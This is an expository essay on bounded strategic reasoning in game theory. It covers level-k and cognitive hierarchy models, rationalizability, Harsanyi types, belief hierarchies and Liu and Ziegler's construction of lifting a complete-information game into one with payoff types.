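# Turning complete-information games into games of incomplete information, and what this shows about bounded reasoning

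## Games, reasoning levels and the idea of a lift

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a number, called a payoff, for each player at every combination of actions. A game has complete information when the actions and payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that every player knows them, every player knows that the others know them, and so on without end. It has incomplete information when at least one player doesn't know something about another, most often the other's payoffs. The standard example is an auction in which each bidder knows what a painting is worth to her but can only guess what it is worth to her rivals.

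A theorist can turn a game of complete information into one of incomplete information by adding something the players do not know about each other. In the theory of global games, economists make the payoffs uncertain in a game with several plausible outcomes, and this uncertainty leaves only one of those outcomes. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, instead make players uncertain about what kind of reasoner they face. They call this "lifting" the original game and use it to describe people who reason only a few steps about each other's thinking.

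Oskar Morgenstern, who later co-wrote the founding book of game theory, observed in 1935 that the chain of guesses people make about one another's reactions "breaks off comparatively soon". Since the 1990s, experimental economists have modeled this limit, most often with the level-k model or the cognitive hierarchy model. Both models assign each player a number, called her level, and both often predict people's first attempts at an unfamiliar game better than standard theory does. In both models, it is unclear whether the number measures how many steps of reasoning a player can carry out or what she believes about her opponent.

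### A game in a table

Liu and Ziegler show the problem with a small game. Player 1 ("she") picks a row, U, M or D, and Player 2 ("he") simultaneously picks a column, l, c or r. Each cell lists her payoff and then his.

| | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | her 3, his 2 | her 2, his 1 | her 1, his 0 |
| **M** | her 2, his 2 | her 3, his 1 | her 2, his 0 |
| **D** | her 1, his 1 | her 1, his 2 | her 3, his 0 |

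This is the complete-information game, G. Since both players know the whole table, player 1 is unsure only of what player 2 will do. Her conjecture is a probability distribution over his actions. Suppose she thinks l and r each have a chance of one quarter and c a chance of one half. Then her expected payoff is 2 from U (3 × ¼ + 2 × ½ + 1 × ¼), 2.5 from M and 1.5 from D. M is her best reply to that conjecture, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff. Game theorists call a player rational if she always chooses a best reply to her conjecture, whether or not the conjecture is sensible.

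Each of player 1's actions is a best reply to some conjecture, because U is best if she is sure of l, M if she is sure of c, and D if she is sure of r. Player 2 does best with l if he expects U or M, and with c if he expects D. His action r is never a best reply, because it gives him 0 in every row while l always gives him at least 1. Game theorists say that l strictly dominates r, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the opponent does. A strictly dominated action cannot be a best reply to any conjecture. The converse also holds in finite games, where an action that is never a best reply is strictly dominated, either by another action or by a lottery over the player's other actions.

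### Four rounds of elimination

A rational player 2 will not choose r. This alone does not restrict player 1's choice, but if she believes that he is rational, she can eliminate column r. Against the remaining columns, l and c, D gives her 1 in either case, while U gives her 3 or 2 and M gives her 2 or 3. D was worth choosing only as a reply to r, so she eliminates D as well.

In the third round, if player 2 believes that player 1 is rational and that she believes he is, he expects her to play U or M. Against either, l gives him 2 and c gives him 1, so he eliminates c. In the fourth round, player 1 anticipates this reasoning and expects l, so she eliminates M, which gives her 2, and keeps U, which gives her 3. Only the pair (U, l) remains.

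An action is rationalizable if it survives every round of this procedure, and n-rationalizable if it survives the first n rounds. In the example, D is 1-rationalizable but not 2-rationalizable, and M survives until round three. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) and *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce, 1984) introduced the idea in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Bernheim and Pearce each asked what follows from the players' rationality without assuming that they guess each other's choices correctly.

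The number n can be read as the number of rounds of reasoning a player carries out, called her order of reasoning. To believe something here means to assign it probability one. To settle on U, player 1 needs four rounds. She must be rational, believe that player 2 is rational, believe that he believes she is rational, and believe that he believes that she believes he is rational. Under common belief in rationality, the rounds never end, so everyone believes that everyone is rational, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, credit the proof that rationalizability matches this unlimited condition to Tan and Werlang and to Bernheim.

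The pair (U, l) is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which each is a best reply to the other. Equilibrium is the usual solution in economics, but it requires more than rationality at every order, because the players' conjectures must also be correct. That may be a fair assumption after long practice, but in a game played for the first time it is hard to see where correct conjectures would come from. Rationalizability doesn't require them, but it can rule out fewer actions. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, no action is dominated, so rationalizability rules out nothing.

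### The level-k model

Experiments suggest that people meeting a game for the first time rarely get to the end of such a procedure. The best-known test is the beauty contest, named after a passage in which John Maynard Keynes compared investors to newspaper readers guessing which faces other readers would find prettiest. Each participant picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to some fraction of the average, often two thirds, wins a prize. Repeated elimination leads to zero, but laboratory groups usually average between 20 and 35, as Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) report in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of this research by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), finds peaks in the guesses near 50 multiplied once, twice or three times by the fraction, which for two thirds means near 33, 22 and 15. The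 same kind of peaks appeared among more than 7,500 newspaper readers who played by post or online for a similar study, and in far smaller laboratory groups.

A person who guesses 33 seems to reason that others will pick at random, so that the average will be about 50. One who guesses 22 seems to expect others to guess 33. The level-k model generalizes this reasoning. Crawford and colleagues trace it to Rosemarie Nagel's beauty-contest experiments of 1995 and to two papers by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994) and *On Players Models of Other Players* (1995). The model starts with an anchor, p, which describes the assumed behaviour of level-0 players as a probability distribution over actions for each player's role. A level-1 player chooses a best reply to the anchor, a level-2 player chooses a best reply to a level-1 opponent, and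 in general a level-k player chooses a best reply to a level k−1 opponent. If several actions tie, Liu and Ziegler keep them all, so the model gives a set of choices at each level.

Most applications use a uniform anchor, in which level 0 picks every action with equal probability. Level-0 players need not exist. Crawford and colleagues treat level 0 as level-1 players' model of their opponents, and report that estimates of the share of level-0 players in real groups are usually zero or close to it. The anchor still matters because every higher level is defined from it.

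For the running game, Liu and Ziegler consider a deliberately odd anchor in which level-0 player 1 always picks D and level-0 player 2 always picks r. Elimination removes both actions, so this is about as naive a starting point as the game allows. At level 1, player 1's best reply to r is D, which gives her 3, and player 2's best reply to D is c, which gives him 2. At level 2, she replies to c with M, while he still faces D and stays with c. At level 3, she still faces c and stays with M, but he now faces M and moves to l. At level 4, she faces l and picks U. Both players' actions stay the same at all higher levels.

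| Level or round k | Level-k choices, anchor (D, r) | Player 1's actions left after k rounds | Player 2's actions left after k rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, c | U, M, D | l, c |
| 2 | M, c | U, M | l, c |
| 3 | M, l | U, M | l |
| 4 | U, l | U | l |

In every row, the level-k choice is among the actions that survive k rounds of elimination. This holds in any two-player game, whatever the anchor. A level-2 player replies to an action that is itself a best reply, so she behaves as if she believed her opponent to be rational, and each further level adds one more layer of belief. But the table does not show that a level-2 player has carried out exactly two orders of reasoning about rationality. She has replied to a prediction about c, and she may have reached that prediction without considering dominance.

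The same game would be a less useful illustration with the uniform anchor. Level 1 would already be (M, l) and level 2 would be (U, l), so most of the differences between levels would disappear.

### The cognitive hierarchy model

A level-3 player in the level-k model is certain that her opponent is at level 2. If she has noticed that people differ, this is a strange thing to be certain of. Camerer and colleagues replaced it with a spread of beliefs. In their cognitive hierarchy model there is a distribution f over levels, with f(0) the share of level-0 players in the population, f(1) the share of level 1, and so on. A level-k player believes that her opponent comes from one of the levels below her own, and she gets the relative sizes of those levels right. Her belief is the true distribution cut off at k−1 and scaled up so that it adds to one:

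f_k(t) = f(t) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)], for t = 0, 1, …, k−1.

She then chooses a best reply to the resulting mixture of behaviour. Level 1 is the same as in the level-k model, because level 0 is the only level below it. The two models can differ from level 2 on.

Camerer and colleagues model the share of players at each level with the Poisson distribution, f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!, where τ is the average level. They derive it by assuming that each extra step strains working memory, so that the ratio of one level's share to the share of the level below shrinks in proportion to 1/k. An average of about 1.5 fits data from many games. At that value, 22 per cent of players are at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2, and the rest higher. A level-2 player ignores everyone from level 2 up, so she rescales the shares of levels 0 and 1 to 40 and 60 per cent. In the beauty contest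 with two thirds, she expects an average of about 40 and guesses 27, while a level-2 player in the level-k model guesses 22.

In the running game, with the anchor (D, r) and the same average level, the cognitive hierarchy model gives quite different results from level-k. Level 1 is (D, c) as before. At level 2, player 1 expects r with probability 0.4 and c with probability 0.6, and her best reply is M, with an expected payoff of 2.6 against 1.8 for D and 1.6 for U. Player 2 faces D from both lower levels and chooses c. The difference from level-k appears at level 3, where player 2 expects D with probability 0.69, from levels 0 and 1 together, and M with probability 0.31. His expected payoff is 1.69 from c and 1.31 from l, so he still chooses c. He does the same at every higher level, because levels 0 and 1 make up more than half of the whole population and c is better for him whenever D is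 more likely than not. Player 1 therefore meets mostly c and continues to choose M. The elimination procedure removes c in its third round and M in its fourth, yet cognitive hierarchy players of every level from 2 upwards choose them. Crawford and colleagues note that, in general, a level-k player in this model may choose an action that is not k-rationalizable. The result depends on the average level. If it is 2 instead of 1.5, player 2 switches to l from level 4 on.

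In both models, players ignore the possibility of meeting someone of their own level or above. Camerer and colleagues defend this partly by analogy with the overconfidence that psychologists find people have about many skills, and partly on practical grounds. If level-3 players allowed for other level-3 players, their choices would have to be consistent with each other, and the model would need the kind of circular solution it was meant to avoid. They also tried the level-k assumption that everyone else is exactly one step behind. It fitted the data about as well, but a level-k player's beliefs about the population become less accurate as k rises, whereas in their own model they become more accurate.

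### Two explanations for one choice

Suppose that an experimenter accepts the anchor (D, r) and watches player 1 choose M. In the level-k model this is the choice of a level-2 player (or of a level-3 player, a case set aside here). She may have worked out that a simple-minded player 2 would expect D and answer with c, replied to c with M, and been unable to take the argument any further. Or she may be able to follow all four rounds of elimination easily and have seen that they lead to U, but chosen M because she expected a level-1 opponent who would choose c, against which M pays 3 and U pays 2.

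We cannot tell these two people apart from the payoffs and the choice of M, but they would behave differently in other situations. If player 1 is told that her opponent is a game theorist who will carry the reasoning through to the end, the able player now expects l and moves to U. The player who reached her limit at two steps cannot work out what such an opponent will do, so the news gives her no reason to choose U. An economist who wants to apply a level estimated in one setting to another, say from students to professional bidders, needs to know which kind of person produced it.

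Researchers have never agreed on what a player's reasoning level means. Georganas, Healy and Weber describe it as the number of best replies a player works through, a measure of her own sophistication. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, note that economists have typically attributed limited reasoning to cognitive bounds, and object that a person may be able to reason about a rational opponent but not believe that she has one. Crawford and colleagues also lean towards the view that people stop at low levels mainly because they expect others to, though they call the evidence inconclusive.

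Some of the founding papers treat a player's level as reflecting both limits on reasoning and beliefs about others. Stahl and Wilson sorted people in their 1995 experiment into five types, which differ both in their model of other players and in their ability to find the best choice. Camerer and colleagues justify a single formula on both grounds, saying that players overlook higher levels because the brain has limits and overlook their own level because they are overconfident. Both may well influence people's choices. Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2026), in *Reasoning about Others' Reasoning*, conclude from experiments designed to separate the two influences that neither limits nor beliefs alone account for level-k behaviour. But k then combines both influences in one number, so a distribution of levels fitted to data confounds them, as Liu and Ziegler argue in the 2026 revision of their paper.

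### What the lift does

Liu and Ziegler make explicit what the older models leave in the background. The lifted game, Ĝ, keeps the players and actions of G and gives each player a list of possible payoff types, numbered 0, 1, 2 and upwards. Only she knows which type is hers. (The construction described next determines how this changes the payoffs.) Crawford and colleagues had remarked that the "types" of level-k models have "no relation to private-information variables"; Liu and Ziegler turn them into such variables. Player 1's conjecture now covers both player 2's type and his action, so she can believe, for example, that he is probably of type 1 and that, if he is, he will choose c. The level k becomes a label, and a belief restriction gives it content by explicitly limiting the conjectures that a player with that label may hold. The order of reasoning n stays separate and, as in G, counts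 the rounds of belief in rationality that the player carries out. The able player who chose M then has type 2 and no ceiling on n, while the player who had reached her limit also has a ceiling on n. The experimenter still cannot tell these players apart from the choice of M alone, but the two explanations can now be stated separately within the same model.

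## Adding types and payoffs to a complete-information game

The types in the lifted game come from Harsanyi (1967), *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. In the 1960s game theorists had good tools for games whose payoffs everyone knew, but few for games such as a price war between two firms whose owners do not know each other's costs. Harsanyi explained why such games had resisted analysis and found a way to analyze them. Liu and Ziegler use his types in the opposite direction, adding them to a game of complete information.

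### The regress of expectations

Suppose owner 1 has to set a price. Her best price depends on the price she expects from owner 2, and therefore on his costs, which she can only guess. Harsanyi called this guess a first-order expectation. But owner 2's price also depends on his guess about her costs, so she needs a second-order expectation about his first-order one, then a third-order expectation, and so on indefinitely. If each expectation is a probability distribution, the second-order one is a distribution over distributions. The number of expectations also grows with the number of players. Among five players, each has four first-order expectations and sixteen second-order ones. Robert Aumann had shown that distributions over distributions can be defined rigorously, but Harsanyi thought any model built on them would be too cumbersome to use.

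He proposed to bundle everything private about a player into one label, her type. It covers what she alone knows about the payoffs, such as her costs, and also her beliefs about the other players. She knows her own type, and the others know only the list of types she might be. Suppose that each owner has two types, low costs and high costs, and that both owners know how likely each combination is:

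| | His costs are low | His costs are high |
|---|---|---|
| **Her costs are low** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Her costs are high** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If her costs are low, she knows that she is in the top row, so she gives his low-cost type a probability of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If his costs are low, he gives her low-cost type a probability of 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If they are high, he gives it 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. So when her costs are low, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he gives her low-cost type a probability of two thirds and a 20 per cent chance that he gives it one quarter. This is her second-order expectation. The higher-order ones follow in the same way, so the four probabilities in the table determine the whole infinite sequence.

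Harsanyi then imagined that the two types are drawn at random at the start of the game and that each owner learns only his or her own. Everyone knows the rules of this new game, including the odds of the draw, so it has complete information. The owners lack only the result of an earlier move, which game theorists call imperfect information. Theorists already knew how to analyze card games, in which players likewise know the deck but not each other's hands.

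Harsanyi postulated that a player would choose the same way in the lottery game as in the original one if the strategies, types and payoffs were the same and her beliefs equaled the lottery's probabilities given her type. He reasoned that someone who maximizes her expected payoff treats a personal probability exactly as she would treat an equal objective one. The lottery did not have to be real. He also described it as drawing players from populations with a mixture of types, which is close to how Camerer and colleagues think of reasoning levels spread through a population.

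The lottery works only if one distribution can generate all the players' beliefs, and no single distribution can generate the beliefs in level-k models. Suppose a lottery sometimes paired a level-2 player 1 with a level-1 player 2. On learning his own level, player 2 would have to allow for an opponent at level 2, but a level-1 player is certain that his opponent is at level 0. Harsanyi's colleague Reinhard Selten suggested avoiding this problem by treating each type as a separate player and holding the lottery only after all of them had chosen. The price war would then have four players. Harsanyi noted that theorists could always build such a game, even when no single lottery fits the beliefs.

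### Why payoffs are enough

Players can be ignorant of many things besides costs. Harsanyi sorted these into three kinds: the physical outcome of each combination of choices, how much the players value each outcome, and which strategies they have available. He argued that a theorist can model all three as ignorance of payoffs. A payoff is the value a player places on the outcome of everyone's choices, so a player who is unsure about outcomes or tastes is unsure about payoffs.

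Uncertainty about which strategies a player has takes one more step to convert into uncertainty about payoffs. Suppose player 1 does not know whether player 2 can use some strategy. The theorist can make the strategy available to player 2 in every case, but give him a disastrous payoff for using it in the cases where he was supposed to lack it. Player 2 will never use it in those cases, so the analysis is unchanged. Harsanyi's example was an army that does not know how many guns the enemy has. The army is ignorant of the outcome if a strategy means firing a given percentage of one's guns, and of what the enemy can do if it means firing a given number. Both descriptions lead to the same uncertain payoffs.

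The same method handles uncertainty about what others know. If player 1 is unsure whether player 2 has heard some piece of news, she is unsure whether he can make his action depend on it, and therefore which strategies are available to him.

Harsanyi's list does not include how far the opponent reasons, because he assumed that every player maximizes expected payoff. Adding reasoning levels to his framework therefore requires deciding how a player's level affects her payoffs and beliefs. Liu and Ziegler give level 0 different payoffs from the other levels, which differ from one another only in their beliefs.

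### From the original game to the lifted game

Harsanyi started with a game whose players did not know each other's payoffs and turned it into a game of complete but imperfect information. The lift starts with a game whose payoffs everyone knows and adds types to it, which produces the kind of game Harsanyi started with. A theorist could then apply Harsanyi's lottery to the lifted game, but Liu and Ziegler attach no probabilities to the types. They call the lifted game a "game with payoff uncertainty", partly because economists use the term "incomplete information" for several things.

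The construction is short. The complete-information game G has two players, a finite set of actions for each, and payoffs π₁ and π₂, which depend on both players' actions. Each player i now receives an endless list of types, θ(i,0), θ(i,1), θ(i,2) and so on. In the lifted game Ĝ, player i's payoff from a pair of actions a is

u_i(θ(i,k), a) = 0 if k = 0, and u_i(θ(i,k), a) = π_i(a) if k ≥ 1.

The running game has infinitely many combinations of types but only four payoff tables. If both players are of type 1 or higher, the table is the original one. If player 1 is of type 1 or higher and player 2 is of type 0, it becomes:

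| | l | c | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | her 3, his 0 | her 2, his 0 | her 1, his 0 |
| **M** | her 2, his 0 | her 3, his 0 | her 2, his 0 |
| **D** | her 1, his 0 | her 1, his 0 | her 3, his 0 |

If only player 1 is of type 0, her payoffs are zero and player 2's are the same as in the original game. If both players are of type 0, all payoffs are zero.

Player 1's payoffs do not depend on player 2's type, so she cares about his type only because it affects what he will do. Suppose she assigns probability one quarter to facing type 0, whom she expects to choose r, and three quarters to facing type 1, whom she expects to choose c. Her expected payoff is 1.75 from U, 2.75 from M and 1.5 from D, so she chooses M. She would also choose M if she were certain of facing type 0 and expected him to choose r with probability one quarter and c otherwise, because her best reply depends only on the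 total probability of each action.

The types begin to matter when player 1 asks whether her conjecture is reasonable. In the original game G, no rational player 2 chooses r. In the lifted game, a rational player 2 of type 1 still never chooses r, but for type 0 it is as good as any other action. Player 1 can therefore expect r from type 0 and still believe that player 2 is rational. In G, she could not hold both beliefs.

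### What to do about level 0

Level 0 was a problem in the older models because its behaviour comes from outside the theory, and a player who picks actions at random or always picks a dominated one is not maximizing anything in G. Giving level 0 a constant payoff of zero makes every action a best reply, so Liu and Ziegler can assume that all types are rational. They regard this as a convenience and do not claim that naive people are really indifferent.

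Liu and Ziegler also considered giving type 0 payoffs that make the anchor optimal. With the anchor (D, r), for example, player 2's type 0 could receive 1 for choosing r and 0 for anything else, making r his only best reply. They state that all their results would still hold. But each anchor would then need its own lifted game. With constant payoffs, the same lifted game works for every anchor, and the anchor enters through what the other types believe about type 0.

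Tailored payoffs can determine which actions level 0 might choose, but beliefs would still have to determine how often he chooses each. For example, if the anchor has player 2 choose l with probability 0.7 and c with probability 0.3, payoffs that make both actions optimal must make him indifferent between them, and an indifferent player could just as well choose each half the time. With a uniform anchor, the two approaches coincide, since payoffs that make every action optimal against any opponent have to be the same for all his actions.

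*Level-k Reasoning, Cognitive Hierarchy, and Rationalizability* (Liu, 2024), the forerunner of the joint paper, also used the zero payoff for type 0, but it required every other type to expect type 0 to play uniformly at random. The joint paper allows any anchor, so one can ask how much of a prediction comes from the anchor.

Because type 0's payoff is constant, it does not change when the payoffs in the original game do. If an experimenter adds 20 to player 2's payoff from l in every row of the running example, all his types from 1 upwards have a stronger reason to choose l, but type 0 still gets zero from it. The larger payoff can affect a naive player only through a change in the anchor, and the lifted game does not specify how the anchor should change.

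### A label or a measure of ability

Types 1 and 7 have the same payoffs, and nothing else distinguishes them so far, so swapping their numbers would not change the game. Liu and Ziegler insist that k is only an index and implies nothing about intelligence or effort. In the July 2025 version of their paper, they concede that even the term "payoff type" may mislead, since only type 0 has different payoffs, but they keep it because it is standard.

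The bound k is usually read as a limit on ability. *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014) describes an agent with bound k as someone who can work through at most k rounds of best replies, so a level-2 player ignores opponents at level 3 because she cannot simulate them. In the lifted game, by contrast, every type can reason without limit. A type-2 player who believes that her opponent is below her, and that everyone else reasons about levels in the same way, stops after two steps because further steps would not change her answer. A researcher who thinks real people also run out of capacity can add a ceiling on the order of reasoning n, and Liu and Ziegler note that their results then hold up to that ceiling.

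Treating k as a label also prevents miscounting reasoning steps. Liu's example is the two-thirds beauty contest with only two players. The lower number always wins, so 0 can never lose, and any type from 1 upwards who allows for a randomly choosing opponent picks 0 straight away. A type-5 player needs only one step, so an experimenter who assumed she had carried out five would be wrong. The type's number gives at most an upper limit on the useful steps.

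A real objection to the label reading is that the lifted game then specifies very little by itself. All the psychology is in the beliefs, so two researchers can use the same lifted game to describe quite different people. Keeping the psychology separate from the game still seems to me right for the question at hand, because building an ability into the type would again mix up limits with beliefs.

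### How new the lift is

Liu and Ziegler's claim that their approach is novel "to the best of our knowledge" needs narrowing. Strzalecki had already formally modelled players who are unsure of each other's levels, in what he presents as an application of Harsanyi's types. Each of his types consists of a bound on reasoning and a belief about the opponents' types, whose bounds must be lower. His level 0 is a "nonrational and nonstrategic type" who may take any action. Liu and Ziegler's indifferent type 0 may also take any action, so the two give the same prediction about behaviour.

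Liu and Ziegler acknowledge Strzalecki in the same footnote as their claim, and say the two models differ in what they specify. Strzalecki's model specifies each type's beliefs about levels. The lifted game leaves those beliefs unspecified, so a theorist can impose a condition such as "the opponent is of a lower type" and ask what follows from it alone. The lifted game also makes level 0 rational, so Liu and Ziegler can use existing theorems about rational players whose beliefs satisfy stated conditions. These changes are useful, but private uncertainty about levels was not new in 2025, and the zero payoff goes back at least to Liu's 2024 paper.

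### Two older lifts

Economists had been adding types to games with known payoffs for decades, though for other reasons. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, wanted to explain why people would randomize. In the only equilibrium of matching pennies, both players choose heads half the time, but a player who expects this is indifferent between heads and tails and so has no reason to choose each half the time.

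Harsanyi gave each player a small private taste for heads or tails. In matching pennies, each player wins or loses 1. Suppose each also receives a bonus for choosing heads, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01 and seen only by that player. If player 1 expects heads and tails to be equally likely, she chooses heads when her bonus is positive and tails when it is negative. By the same reasoning, so does player 2. Each now has a definite best reply, but because neither sees the other's bonus, each expects the other to choose heads half the time. As the bonuses shrink to zero, the game approaches ordinary matching pennies, and the players still choose heads half the time, as in its mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi showed that the same construction works for mixed equilibria in almost all finite games.

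The second lift adds the possibility that a player is committed to a rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. If they play a known number of rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the last, hence none in the one before, and so on back to the first. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982) assumed a small chance that one player always plays tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. They found that the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. An ordinary player cooperates for most of the game because defecting would reveal that he is not the committed type.

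Level 0 resembles the tit-for-tat player in that neither has to exist, as long as others think they might meet one. But the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player is small and known to both players, while a type-1 player in the lifted game is certain that she faces type 0. And in a game played once, nobody can build a reputation by imitating type 0. Harsanyi's bonuses resemble level 0 less, because they change every player's payoffs slightly and shrink toward zero, whereas the lift completely changes the payoffs of one type and leaves the rest alone.

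### Checking the lifted game against the original

A lift should not change the underlying game. The simplest test is to suppose that all types from 1 upwards are certain that they do not face type 0, that all of them believe the others are certain of this too, and so on. Repeated elimination in Ĝ then gives the same result as in G, because these types have the original payoffs and the type numbers no longer affect what anyone can expect. In the running example, all these types are left with U or l after the same four rounds.

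With type 0 allowed and no limit on beliefs, elimination stops after one round. Player 1 can always justify D by believing that she faces a type 0 who chooses r, and player 2 can justify c by believing that he faces a type 0 who chooses D. All three of her actions and both l and c therefore survive every later round. Elimination is weaker in Ĝ than in G because assuming that player 2 is rational rules out less. This is why, under the anchor (D, r), a type-1 player 1 chooses D however many orders of reasoning she carries out, although D fails the second round of elimination in G. Her choice is not a mistake, because she believes that her opponent is a rational type 0.

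If each type is certain that its opponent is exactly one level lower, the two games give the same predictions for high enough types. Liu and Ziegler prove that, after n rounds of reasoning, any type k of at least n has only actions left that survive n rounds of elimination in the original game. When k is greater than n, the two sets of actions are identical. So if elimination solves a game in n rounds, every type from n upwards has that same solution, whatever the anchor. The running game takes four rounds, so types 4 and above choose U and l even if they think level 0 would do something absurd. Cognitive hierarchy beliefs don't guarantee this, because they put some weight on type 0 at every level.

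The remaining weight on type 0 also keeps rationalizable actions from being ruled out at higher levels. In *Robust Downward Reasoning and Rationalizability*, Liu and Ziegler (2026) let players above level 1 expect any mixture of lower levels except level 0. In some games, an action that is rationalizable in the original game then never appears above level 1, under any anchor. The smallest such game has nine actions, five for one player and four for the other. Two of the first player's five actions are best replies only if she thinks that her opponent's actions c and d are both possible, and no anchor leads to both being played. If higher levels may also reply to level 0, any rationalizable action can appear, because some anchor gives the conjecture that makes it a best reply.

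## Specifying what each type believes

The condition that an opponent must be of a lower type does not determine, for example, how likely a level-2 player thinks it is that her opponent is level 0, or what she thinks a level-1 opponent believes about her. To settle such questions, a theorist has to specify a belief for every type. The standard tool for this is a type space.

### Reading beliefs off a type space

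In the notation of *Interactive Epistemology and Solution Concepts for Games with Asymmetric Information* (Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2008), a type space for two players consists of a set of types T_i and two functions, θ_i and π_i, for each player i. The function θ_i gives each type its payoff type, and π_i gives each type a probability distribution over the opponent's types and any payoff-relevant facts that neither player knows. The lifted game has no such facts, because the players' levels are the only uncertainty and each player knows her own, so π_i is a distribution over the opponent's types alone.

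A type, in Harsanyi's sense, specifies both a player's payoffs and the player's beliefs. A payoff type in the lifted game is only a level, so two types can share a payoff type and hold different beliefs. For instance, one level-2 player may be certain of facing a level-1 opponent, while another thinks a level-0 opponent is more likely. In the example below, each level has exactly one type, so the level can serve as the type's name.

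Suppose each player is of level 0, 1 or 2, with these beliefs:

| Type | Probability that the opponent is level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | not yet specified | not yet specified | not yet specified |
| **Level 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Level 2** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The cognitive hierarchy model gives the level-2 row when the population has twice as many people at level 0 as at level 1. If the levels follow a Poisson distribution, this ratio implies an average level of one half.

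A type's first-order belief is its distribution over the opponent's level. Its second-order belief is a joint distribution over the opponent's level and the opponent's own first-order belief. Both come from adding up probabilities in the type space:

h¹(t)[m] = the sum of π(t)[s] over all opponent types s of level m

h²(t)[m, q] = the sum of π(t)[s] over all opponent types s of level m whose first-order belief is q

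Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007) define every higher order by the same recursion in *Interim correlated rationalizability*. At order k, they add up the probabilities of all opponent types that agree on the facts and on every belief up to order k−1. The infinite list h¹, h², h³, … is the type's belief hierarchy.

Let b stand for the first-order belief of level 0, which is still missing. The other two types then have these beliefs:

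| Type | First-order belief | Second-order belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | He is level 0 | He is level 0 and holds b |
| **Level 2** | He is level 0 with probability 2/3, level 1 with probability 1/3 | With probability 2/3 he is level 0 and holds b; with probability 1/3 he is level 1 and certain that she is level 0 |

So the level-2 player thinks there is a one-third chance that her opponent has badly underrated her. At the third order, she assigns the same probability of one third to facing an opponent who is certain that she is level 0 and holds b. If we delete the part of the second-order belief that concerns the opponent's beliefs, we get the first-order belief. Game theorists call a hierarchy coherent when its orders agree in this way, and any hierarchy that comes from a type space is coherent.

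### Filling in level 0

Level-k models don't specify what a level-0 player believes, because the anchor determines her behaviour. A type space, however, needs a belief for every type, and the level-0 belief b must be specified because it appears in the second-order beliefs of levels 1 and 2.

Suppose one theorist makes level 0 certain that the opponent is also level 0, and another has level 0 put probability one third on each level. In the first theorist's type space, the level-1 player is certain that her opponent is certain she is level 0, while in the second's she is certain that he gives her being level 0 a probability of only one third. Levels 1 and 2 therefore have different belief hierarchies in the two type spaces, from the second order upwards.

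The players' choices are the same in both cases. Level 0's payoff is constant, so every action is a best reply for her whatever b is. A level-1 player's choice depends on what she expects level 0 to do, and a level-2 player's on what she expects levels 0 and 1 to do, so neither depends on b. With the anchor (D, r) in the running game, the level-1 types choose D and c. A level-2 player 1 expects r with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3, so her expected payoff is 7/3 from M or D and 4/3 from U.

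The constant payoffs are essential. If level 0 had the original payoffs and was certain of facing another level 0, she would be an ordinary player who believed her opponent was one too. She would go through all four rounds of elimination and choose U. The anchor is a belief about actions, not types, so a theorist has to add it to the type space as a separate assumption.

### The universal type space

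A small type space rules out many beliefs. In the example, no type above level 0 thinks a level-2 opponent is possible, and every type takes for granted that level 2 considers a level-0 opponent twice as likely as a level-1 opponent. A real player may believe otherwise. In *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* (1985), Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir constructed a type space that includes every coherent hierarchy of beliefs. Game theorists call it the universal type space.

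The construction starts from the uncertain facts, here the players' levels. It collects all possible first-order beliefs about them, then all joint distributions over the facts and the opponent's first-order beliefs, and so on, keeping only the coherent sequences. A player with coherent beliefs might still think that her opponent's beliefs are incoherent, so Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel's *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (1993) also requires common certainty of coherency. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) calls the remaining sequences "hereditarily coherent". Each of these infinite sequences is equivalent to a single probability distribution over the facts and the opponent's types, which is the form Harsanyi proposed.

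*Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type* (Pintér, 2008) distinguishes two properties of the universal type space. The space is universal, meaning that every type space of the kind under study maps into it in exactly one belief-preserving way. It is also complete, which means roughly that every probability distribution over its types is the belief of some type. A theorist who works in this space cannot accidentally exclude a belief.

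Whether every hierarchy belongs to some type depends on the mathematical structure of the facts. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) proves that a space with all coherent hierarchies exists when the facts form a compact metrizable set, as any finite list of levels does. The lifted game has an infinite list of levels, which is not compact in the natural sense, but Brandenburger and Dekel's version of the result covers it. Such a space can fail to exist in more exotic settings. Meier's *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* shows that there is no universal type space if beliefs need only be finitely additive and every set of types, however irregular, must have a probability.

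The universal type space is too large to compute with. Gossner and Veiel (2026), in *Strategic Type Spaces*, note that even with only two possible facts, a first-order belief can be any number in the interval from 0 to 1. A second-order belief is a distribution over the facts and that interval, and each higher order is built the same way. *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on how to price information, accepts the universal space as the correct general answer but calls it "useless for computation".

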